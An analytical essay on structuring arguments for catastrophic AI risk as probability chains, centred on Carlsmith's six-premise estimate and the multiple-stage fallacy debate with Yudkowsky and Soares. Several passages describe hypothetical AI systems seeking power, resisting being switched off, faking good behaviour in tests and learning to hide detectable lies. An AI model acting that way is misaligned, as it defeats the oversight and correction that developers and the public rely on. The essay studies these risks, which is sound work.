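# Setting out arguments for catastrophic AI risk as explicit chains of evidence

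## What it means to set out an argument as a chain of evidence

Arguments for catastrophic AI risk try to show that AI systems could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. They usually require that companies build very capable systems, that something goes wrong with those systems, and that nobody can correct it in time. Setting out such an argument explicitly means writing down each claim, marking which claims support which, and in some versions giving each a probability. Lawyers have worked on similar problems for more than a century, since the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore began charting trial evidence, and intelligence analysts have developed their own techniques. People disagree about whether these methods improve arguments about AI.

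### An informal argument and what it leaves out

One popular argument goes as follows. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. AI systems may one day be more intelligent than humans. They may therefore one day control humanity's fate, and that could end in disaster.

A *premise* is a claim that an argument takes as a starting point, and an *inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion. The chimpanzee argument has two stated premises and at least two doubtful inferences. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. The inference from greater intelligence to control therefore needs a further premise,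 perhaps about the size of the gap, or about what culture and technology add to intelligence. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can steer much of the process that produces an AI system, so the comparison works only if that steering turns out to be inadequate.

The inference from control to disaster has no stated support. It holds only if the systems have goals that conflict with human interests and act on them, people fail to stop them, and the damage is lasting. A listener who already expects all this will find the argument complete, but someone who doubts one of these claims will find it weak and may not be able to say why.

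Gaps like these are common in talk about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers almost always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal premises and about two fifths of their definitions and value judgements. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared the permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He didn't state the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The models had to infer the missing premises by assuming that each speaker was making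 sense, so the percentages depend partly on how the models interpreted the speakers.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives a tighter version of the case for catastrophe. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from these premises, so a critic has to dispute at least one of them. The paper identifies four main ways they could fail. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones with dangerous goals.

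### Credence, dependence and the chain rule

None of these claims is certain, so a person weighing them needs a *credence* in each one. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). People can have credences about events that will happen at most once, and about the past. For example, a juror who does not know whether the defendant was at the scene of a crime can have a credence of 0.7 that the defendant was there. Most scholars who apply probability to trials understand probabilities as degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

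A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. With a vertical bar for "given", the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

The order of the letters matters. On a roll of a die, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/3, but the probability of an even number given a two is 1.

Two claims are *dependent* if learning that one is true should change the credence in the other. If it should not, they are independent, and the probability that both are true is simply the product of their separate probabilities. For dependent claims that product is wrong. The correct formula comes from rearranging the definition above, and with a third claim added it reads

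P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

An argument is a *conditional chain* if each premise is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The *chain rule* gives the probability that all the premises hold, however many there are.

The chain rule is a theorem that holds however the claims depend on one another, so mistakes come from the numbers people put into it. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.5 that AI systems will become extremely powerful and 0.3 that human oversight of AI will fail, but 0.5 that oversight will fail if the systems become extremely powerful. The chain rule then gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will happen. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.3 gives 0.15, which is too low because the 0.3 doesn't assume that the systems are extremely powerful.

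Cappelen and colleagues explain their own calculation with four coins, one for each way to survive. Humanity tosses them in order and survives if any coin lands heads, while four tails in a row mean destruction. With four fair coins, the probability of destruction is 0.5 multiplied by itself four times, or 6.25%. If each coin has a 90% chance of heads, the probability drops to one in ten thousand, and if each has a 10% chance, it rises to about 66%. The number to multiply for each coin is its chance of tails given that every earlier coin landed tails, and estimating that honestly is harder than doing the multiplication. For the fourth coin, a person must picture a world in which research did not stall, no ban held and the systems' goals turned out to be dangerous, and estimate how well oversight would work in that world.

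### Evidence that arrives through a middle step

The chain rule combines credences but does not show how evidence should change them. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and has no bearing on it if the ratio is exactly 1.

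Judging the strength of evidence requires both halves of the ratio. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor in a child abuse case offers evidence that the child rocks back and forth, which only 3% of children who have not been abused do. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

Multiplying the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose that blood at a crime scene matches a suspect, that the true source would certainly match, and that an unrelated person would match 5% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If other information put the suspect's chance of being the source at 1%, the match raises the odds from 1 to 99 up to 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. The 5% is the chance of a match if the suspect is not the source. Misreading it as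 the chance that the suspect is not the source, given a match, would lead to the false conclusion that the suspect is the source with 95% probability.

Most evidence bears on a hypothesis only through intermediate conclusions. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) calls this *cascaded inference* and credits Wigmore with first noticing that most reasoning from evidence takes this form. Its simplest case is a witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene. The jury has only the testimony, so it has to reason from that to the defendant's presence, and from there to guilt. Schum and Martin write that confusing testimony about an event with the event itself had caused "no end of difficulties" in earlier work on witnesses.

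Numbers make the cost of the extra step visible. Let H be the hypothesis, and suppose that some event has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Anyone who knew for certain that the event had happened would have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Now suppose that the only source is a witness who reports correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the event happened. The witness can report the event because it happened and the witness got it right, or because it did not happen and the witness got it wrong:

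P(report | H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(report | not H) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The ratio for the report is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. If the jury instead hears the first witness's report from a second person, who is also right 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 2.2.

The rarity of the event also matters. Schum and Martin observe that 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4, but that the value of testimony depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ratio. With the same 90% witness and the rarer event, the ratio for the report is 0.132/0.108, or about 1.2. Most of this witness's reports of a rare event would be false alarms, so a report is very weak evidence, even though the event itself would be as strong evidence as before.

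These calculations assume that the witness's accuracy does not depend on whether H is true. Suppose instead that the witness may be the real culprit and, if so, would want to place the defendant at the scene. The testimony can then raise the probability that the defendant was there, and the defendant's presence can raise the probability of guilt, while the testimony overall lowers the probability of guilt. So even if each link in a chain favours the next, the evidence may not favour the hypothesis.

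Much of the evidence about future AI is cascaded too. A published test in which a model deceives its users is a report of that model's behaviour. That behaviour is evidence about models of its type, which are evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Even a striking result at the bottom of such a chain may give little support to the claim at the top.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that shows how several items of evidence bear on several claims. Arrows join the claims without forming a loop, and each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth and falsity among the claims pointing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three nodes: a suspect's guilt, a blood match with the crime scene, and an eyewitness who places the suspect nearby. Arrows run from guilt to each of the other two. The probability of guilt before any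 evidence is 0.01. A guilty suspect would certainly match and an innocent one would match with probability 0.063, while the eyewitness would place a guilty suspect nearby with probability 0.7 and an innocent one with probability 0.4. The match alone raises the probability of guilt to 0.138. If the eyewitness also places the suspect nearby, it rises to 0.219, and if the eyewitness denies seeing the suspect, it drops to 0.074. Leaving out an arrow between the match and the eyewitness assumes that, once guilt or innocence is known, neither item gives any information about the other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends such networks for cases like a cyberattack in several stages, where simpler models often treat the stages as independent even though each needs the previous one to succeed.

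### Evidence chains and scenario chains

The word "chain" covers two structures that people often confuse. The witness example is an *evidence chain*, which starts from something observable now, such as testimony in court, and runs back to a fact about the past. A *scenario chain* runs forward from present conditions through a series of events that must all occur for the outcome to follow. Most explicit arguments about AI risk are scenario chains, including Carlsmith's, which has six premises running from the feasibility of building advanced AI agents to an existential catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario in much the same way, as a sequence of causal steps from a source of risk to an actual harm.

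*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a typical sequence, in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects in the world and these spread on a large scale. Attempts to intervene fail, and a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left also fail, and the result is extinction or some other permanent loss. The sequence is illustrative, since some steps could coincide and gradual disempowerment might take another route. The paper's main point is that each step needs its own argument. For example, evidence that AI could do serious harm does not show that people would be unable to recover from it. An argument that goes directly from "advanced intelligence" to "human extinction" leaves out the steps that need support.

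A failed link has a different effect in each structure. If the defendant was not at the scene, the testimony no longer supports a guilty verdict, but the defendant may still be guilty of ordering the crime from elsewhere. If one event in a scenario chain does not happen, that scenario does not happen, though a catastrophe might still come about another way.

Adding links to an evidence chain moves the probability back towards its starting point, while adding links to a scenario chain moves it towards zero. In the witness example, a jury that began at 50% would reach 80% if it learned of the event itself, 74% if it heard only the witness, and 69% if it heard only the second-hand report. Further links of the same quality would bring the probability down towards 50%, because a long enough evidence chain carries almost no information. In a scenario chain, ten events in a row, each with a conditional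 probability of 0.9, have only a 35% chance of all occurring.

Real cases mix the two. A prosecutor describes a series of events that must all have occurred, and supports each one with testimony and physical evidence. Likewise, each premise in an AI risk scenario needs evidence, and the inference from that evidence to the premise usually involves uncertain steps. Discrediting one experiment weakens the support for a premise but does not show that the premise is false.

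People disagree about how to handle an argument with this structure. Some think its author should give every premise a conditional probability and multiply them, so that readers can find the exact premise they dispute. Critics reply that splitting a claim into many premises and multiplying cautious numbers makes the risk look smaller than it is. Others want to chart the whole argument, linking each item of evidence to the claim it bears on, and leave out the numbers. The most sceptical think that neither charts nor numbers can be relied on as much as people want to rely on them.

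## The case for giving every premise a probability

The best-known attempt to put a number on every premise is Carlsmith's 2021 report. It covers one route to catastrophe, in which flawed objectives lead AI systems to seek power over people. Carlsmith divides this route into six premises, estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates. He says he mainly wants to help people debate the argument productively, not to push a specific number. He set a deadline of 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true by then.

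The premises concern what he calls *APS systems*, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model includes what they would gain from power over people. For example, such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

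### The six premises and their product

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
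| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is mostly Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by his colleagues' research and by surveys. The survey answers were inconsistent. In 2017, experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. For the full automation of labour by the same date, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith put little weight on those figures, but thought that anyone who gave premise 1 a probability below about 10% would be "weirdly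 confident".

He gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks that people want done. These properties might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. In his sense, there can be an incentive to build something with a dangerous feature even if nobody wants that feature. For example, if people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

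Carlsmith finds premise 3 harder to judge. Developers train systems by selecting for good behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind it, so he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and training hard against visible misbehaviour might be enough. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. A system might fake good behaviour in tests, but Carlsmith thinks that would take a particular pattern of objectives and testers who fail to notice. Developers might also misjudge how dangerous a very useful system is, or knowingly take the risk because their competitors will.

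If premise 3 holds, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use, and Carlsmith doubts that every company and country will be cautious enough. He therefore gives 65% to serious harm. He doesn't go higher because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent mistakes on that scale, and he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. He gives premise 5 only 40% because even a disaster that large would leave humans far from losing control, although he thinks a world that had suffered one would be in a dire position. He says he has thought little about premise 6, and he gives it 95% rather than certainty because the systems might create a good future after taking over.

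### How much the estimate moves

When Carlsmith gave the premises low and high probabilities, their product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The range is this wide because changes to the six premises multiply together. Six premises at 32% each give about 0.1%, six at 61% give about 5%, and six at 86% give about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

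In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He published only the new total, so readers could not see which premises' probabilities had changed, and they lost much of what the format is supposed to offer. Some of the increase must have come from the last four premises or from routes outside the chain, because certainty about the first two would have raised the product only to 9.9%.

Carlsmith (2025) later gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, as he joined a company that builds these systems. The figure can't be compared directly with the 5%, because it has no deadline and he doesn't divide it into premises. He also writes that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working through the most promising plan he knew of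 had made him more pessimistic. In the 2021 argument, that would be a reason to raise the probability of premise 3.

### What the numbers are meant to achieve

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a list sent to the report's reviewers, explains that the organisation prefers even rough probabilities to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Two reviewers could agree that a risk is significant while one has 2% in mind and the other 50%.

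Writing out the premises also shows how much has to go wrong for an AI takeover to happen. Developers have to build the systems, fail to make them safe, deploy them anyway and then fail to correct them, and this whole sequence can seem unlikely even when each step seems likely. A person who imagines the takeover as a single story may not notice that it needs all of these steps.

The numbers can also show where people disagree. Suppose one critic accepts all of Carlsmith's credences except the one for premise 3, which she puts at 5% because she expects safe systems to be easy to build. Another changes only premise 5 to 5%, because he expects people to contain any disaster. Both arrive at about 0.6%, so their totals alone would suggest they agree. But an experiment showing that safety training fails should raise the first critic's estimate a lot and the second's hardly at all.

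The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tried the exercise in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah chose probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then moved to about 4% after deciding that one of the probabilities was too low. Shah differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies. Shah considered the gap between their results tiny compared with the overall uncertainty, which seems right, but the exercise still gave them a specific question to discuss.

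This works only if people understand the premises in the same way. Carlsmith admits he has not worded them precisely enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same claim in mind. For example, people could interpret "much harder" in premise 3 differently. More precise wording would help, but it could exclude scenarios that ought to count. Carlsmith thinks the final outcome, permanent human disempowerment by 2070, is less ambiguous than the steps leading to it.

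### Treating the first two premises as true

A further advantage of the format is that new evidence should enter at the premise it concerns and leave the others alone. If APS systems are now possible and the incentives to build them are clearly strong, the first two credences become 100%, and the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%.

Whether AI agents in late 2026 justify this step depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The planning condition is easy to meet, since Carlsmith already counted the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero as planners. He counts a system as strategically aware if it can answer questions about gaining power roughly as well as a human can and uses the same knowledge when it plans. Current language models can discuss such questions fluently, but it is harder to tell whether that knowledge shapes their plans. Advanced capability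 is the most debatable condition, because it requires systems that can automate powerful kinds of work almost completely. People can reasonably disagree about whether doing parts of that work better than any specialist is enough. The case for premise 2 is simpler, because companies now compete to sell AI agents.

Treating both premises as true therefore seems defensible, though open to dispute, and a little doubt about them would not change the result much. If each premise has a probability of 90% instead of 100%, the product is 8.0%.

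The 2021 numbers already allowed for a doubling of the estimate. They implied a 52% chance that the first two premises would both prove true, which would raise the risk from this route to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would prove false, which would reduce it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average 5.1%, the original estimate. In a later essay, Carlsmith makes the general point that people who face a small risk if some likely event happens can expect to become more worried before they find out that they are safe. But they should not expect to be more worried on average, because then they should be more worried already.

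Whether the last four credences should change is harder to decide. They already assume that the first two premises are true, so learning only that would not change them. But people who watch APS systems arrive also learn when the systems arrived, what they are like and how developers and governments behave, which could change the credences.

The arrival date alone matters a good deal. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covered arrival at any time before 2070, and he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on safety. Arrival in the 2020s removes most of that time. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the amount of time still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research. An early arrival also leaves more than four decades before 2070 for power-seeking to begin and spread, which is a reason to raise the probabilities of premises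 4 and 5.

Early failures could lower the probabilities if people respond well to them. In 2021, Carlsmith preferred early warnings to late ones, because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers have longer to learn from the warnings. He did not expect warnings to be enough on their own. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

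Evidence from 2026 points in both directions. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That supports premise 3, but Pachocki also hopes for voluntary slowdowns, which could lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 if they happen. A forum post, *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, gives a 30% chance that the reaction of AI companies and governments to recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems will be enough to fix the problem. The writer is somewhat more optimistic than a year earlier because the risks now seem more likely to emerge gradually. These are individual judgements, and neither translates directly into a new probability for a premise.

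Modest changes to the later premises would still matter. With the first two premises treated as true, raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% gives about 15%. Lowering premise 4 from 65% to 50% instead gives about 8%, and making both changes gives about 11%. Anyone who keeps the old credences for the later premises and reports 10% is therefore judging that nothing else since 2021 changes them on balance. The arrival of powerful AI agents bears on most of the premises, so updating only one would not account for it.

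Credence in a later premise can rise even when the total risk falls. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a safeguard may mainly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered, so a larger share of those that remain are permanent. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and 20% of catastrophes would be permanent, for a total risk of 2%. If a safeguard cuts the first number to 4% and the second rises to 40%, the total falls to 1.6%. Someone who looked only at the second number would think the safeguard had made things worse.

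### The biases that Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith accepts that multiplying many conditional probabilities can mislead in three ways. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. To judge premise 5, for example, they have to imagine that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and if they keep picturing today's world, their probability may be too low. Second, people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final probability. Someone who gives a claim 81%, but splits it into two parts and gives each 80%, ends up with 64%. Third, the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

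His reply is that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also tried shorter and more positively worded versions, which gave about the same answer, but he doubted that they removed much of the bias. The reply is a good reason to keep the method, but it doesn't show whether critics such as Nate Soares are right that 5% is too low.

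Carlsmith has two other doubts that rearranging the premises would not fix. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as this one generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk, including friends and colleagues, mostly worry about it already. He tried to allow for both problems when choosing his credences, but says this is difficult.

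### Catastrophes outside the chain

Because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, the product covers only part of the risk. In full,

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, but at least one premise false).

The first term is the product of the six credences. The second cannot be negative, so the total is at least 5.1% if the credences are right. Carlsmith gives examples of what the second term covers. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. Systems that don't fully meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

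The 5.1% is a lower bound only for someone who accepts his credences. If premise 3 deserved 10% instead of 40%, the product would be about 1.3%, and the total could be well below 5%. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those that do not involve misaligned power-seeking, such as people using AI to seize power.

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose analysis appeared in October 2026, include a separate term for outcomes that bypass the catastrophe they specify. Let C be a particular kind of AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let E be a permanent loss, which could be human extinction, an irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

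P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The last term includes gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until no institution can take the decisions back. This could happen without any single disaster. Leaving out the term means assuming that its probability is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki do not put a number on either term, and their formula does not revise Carlsmith's estimate, but it covers a kind of outcome that his six premises exclude. If well-behaved systems gradually took over because people kept giving them authority, premise 4 would be false, since no system would have sought power in unintended ways.

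They also refuse to calculate every kind of AI risk by multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, yet a system with no autonomy could still help a malicious person do enormous harm.

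## The case that multiplying premises understates the risk

Carlsmith concedes that multiplying many premises can make a risk look too small, but he still reports about 5%. Some critics think this error, which they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*, largely explains the 5%. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI.

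The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

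The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Using 74% for the last two stages combined raises Silver's original forecast only to 4.6%, which is still low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more cautious wiki article, accepts that a low advance probability might have been reasonable. It faults only the claim that Trump, after passing four stages, would have at most an even chance at each remaining stage. Market traders knew how Trump had won, while Silver had to average over every way he might win. Yudkowsky also chose this forecast after it had gone wrong.

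Everyone in this debate can accept the chain rule, as one commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out. Yudkowsky objects to how people use it, and describes the same three faults that Carlsmith concedes: people update too little on the earlier stages, avoid extreme probabilities, and treat optional stages as required.

### Too little updating on the earlier stages

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept using his 2015 picture of Trump when he should have imagined a candidate who had just won a string of primaries. Even people who know to estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened may adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one.

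Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics works and people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that each of his numbers already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could make that assumption consistently. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter thought it daunting to make such corrections across about 30 probabilities and concluded that Kaufman had probably made some mistakes of this kind, but did not conclude that his answer was badly wrong.

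Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes a similar point about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If someone predicts a series of stages and the first few happen, the stages probably share a common cause, and the person who predicted them probably understood something about what was happening. Both are reasons to think the later stages are more likely.

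Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that the common cause might be a sudden jump in AI capabilities, general institutional incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about AI. He was also thinking of raising his probability for premise 5, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage may be able to do far more. But he saw little connection between some of the other factors, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe and when they arrive.

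He proposes making the common cause a premise. Silver could have asked how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated Trump's chance of winning the nomination separately for each answer. This keeps the probabilities and shows how the stages are connected.

### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage of an argument a probability near 50%. Soares estimates that this pushes the answer for an argument with n stages towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-stage format. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic can always lower the answer by listing more stages.

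The match with the formula is weak evidence that the number of stages influenced Carlsmith's answer. His six credences range from 40% to 95%, so he was not simply choosing numbers near 50%. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, although under the formula, halving the number of stages would raise the answer eightfold. The number of stages may still have influenced his first answer, since he knew that answer when he wrote the shorter version and may have been drawn towards it.

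Soares's own estimate falls when he splits the argument into more premises. He gives the premises of the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and those of the six-premise version 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He takes the drop as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the fallacy, and he thinks the true probability is higher than either result. But a drop of eight points is small next to the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from different opinions about AI. Carlsmith says much the same. He thinks "no" is a live possibility for many premises where Soares is more than 90% confident, and these differences add up.

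A long list of claims can still produce a high probability of catastrophe if some of the estimates are extreme. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* considers eleven claims that could each undercut the case for catastrophe, but reaches 42% before adjusting for what forecasters think, partly because it treats several of the claims as almost certainly false.

Some events also really are as unlikely as multiplying many premises suggests. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you. He thinks that each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that a good breakdown reflects it accurately. In his view the AI argument needs at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives by 2070, that making it safe is difficult, and that people fail. Reasonable people can doubt each of these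 for different reasons, so it is hard to dismiss a three-premise version as artificially long, though six premises may still be too many.

### Optional stages treated as required

Kaufman said he deliberately left out other routes to successful cryonics because the ones people suggested to him all seemed much less likely. Carlsmith takes a similar view of AI takeover, holding that almost any story of it includes great damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and that most also include strong incentives and a hard safety problem.

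Soares expects more risk from scenarios outside the chain, mainly developers accidentally deploying systems that did not even look safe, and strange cases that violate one of Carlsmith's conditions. He gives no number for these scenarios, and Carlsmith doubts that they come close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If they did make up half, Carlsmith's 5% estimate would rise to about 10%, so omitting them could not alone explain most of the disagreement.

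A single premise can also come true in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it has many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough. If so, the premise that AI will outperform humans deserves a high credence, though it can still be multiplied with the other premises in the chain.

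### Survival as the outcome that needs everything to go right

The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into premises. Carlsmith had tried rewording his premises positively, but Soares points out that the result is still a list of alternative ways to survive, any one of which is enough. If each of six ways is given an even chance, the probability of survival comes out at 63/64, or about 98%.

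Soares suggests also breaking survival down into conditions that must all hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares says these are not his own numbers. The same cautious habits can therefore produce a low or a high risk, depending on which outcome a person splits into required steps.

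Carlsmith found this helpful, but replied that survival probably does not need all three. People might get lucky with less time, or a mediocre research field might still solve an easy problem. Suppose that survival has a 30% chance if at least one condition fails. The total is then

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 0.4575, or about 46%.

So Soares's breakdown is open to his own objection about optional stages.

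He developed the idea further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022). The post puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) above 90% within our lifetimes. It argues that for humanity to survive, there must be a way to use early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must accept it and have time to carry it out. Safety researchers must also notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

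Soares expects readers to accuse him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He answers that he does not multiply the probabilities of the items on his list, because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Adding items therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. He thinks he is unlikely to have misjudged it, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

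This avoids the arithmetical mistake, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on one broad judgement. How a pandemic was handled is also limited evidence about how AI would be handled. One reader objected that the post mostly reports what Soares believes, with little about mechanisms or counterarguments. Another noted that it never states as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Both objections seem fair, although Soares calls the post a toy model and has argued for parts of it elsewhere.

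A list of routes to catastrophe needs probabilities, as a chain does. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternatives can inflate an estimate. With ten independent routes at 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If the right number for each route is 2%, the chance is only 18%. Someone reluctant to go below 10% will therefore exaggerate the risk, just as someone reluctant to go above 80% will understate it in a chain.

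The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, makes a related suggestion that does not assume failure is the default. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which dangerous AI systems are very unlikely to appear, now or later, much as players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are likely to win. One possibility is that the major developers agree to slow down, use safer AI to catch dangerous systems, and put a lot of work into safety research.

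Carlsmith's premises can lead readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, taking over. But lasting safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that could take over. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, which a reader who pictures a single careful company could easily miss.

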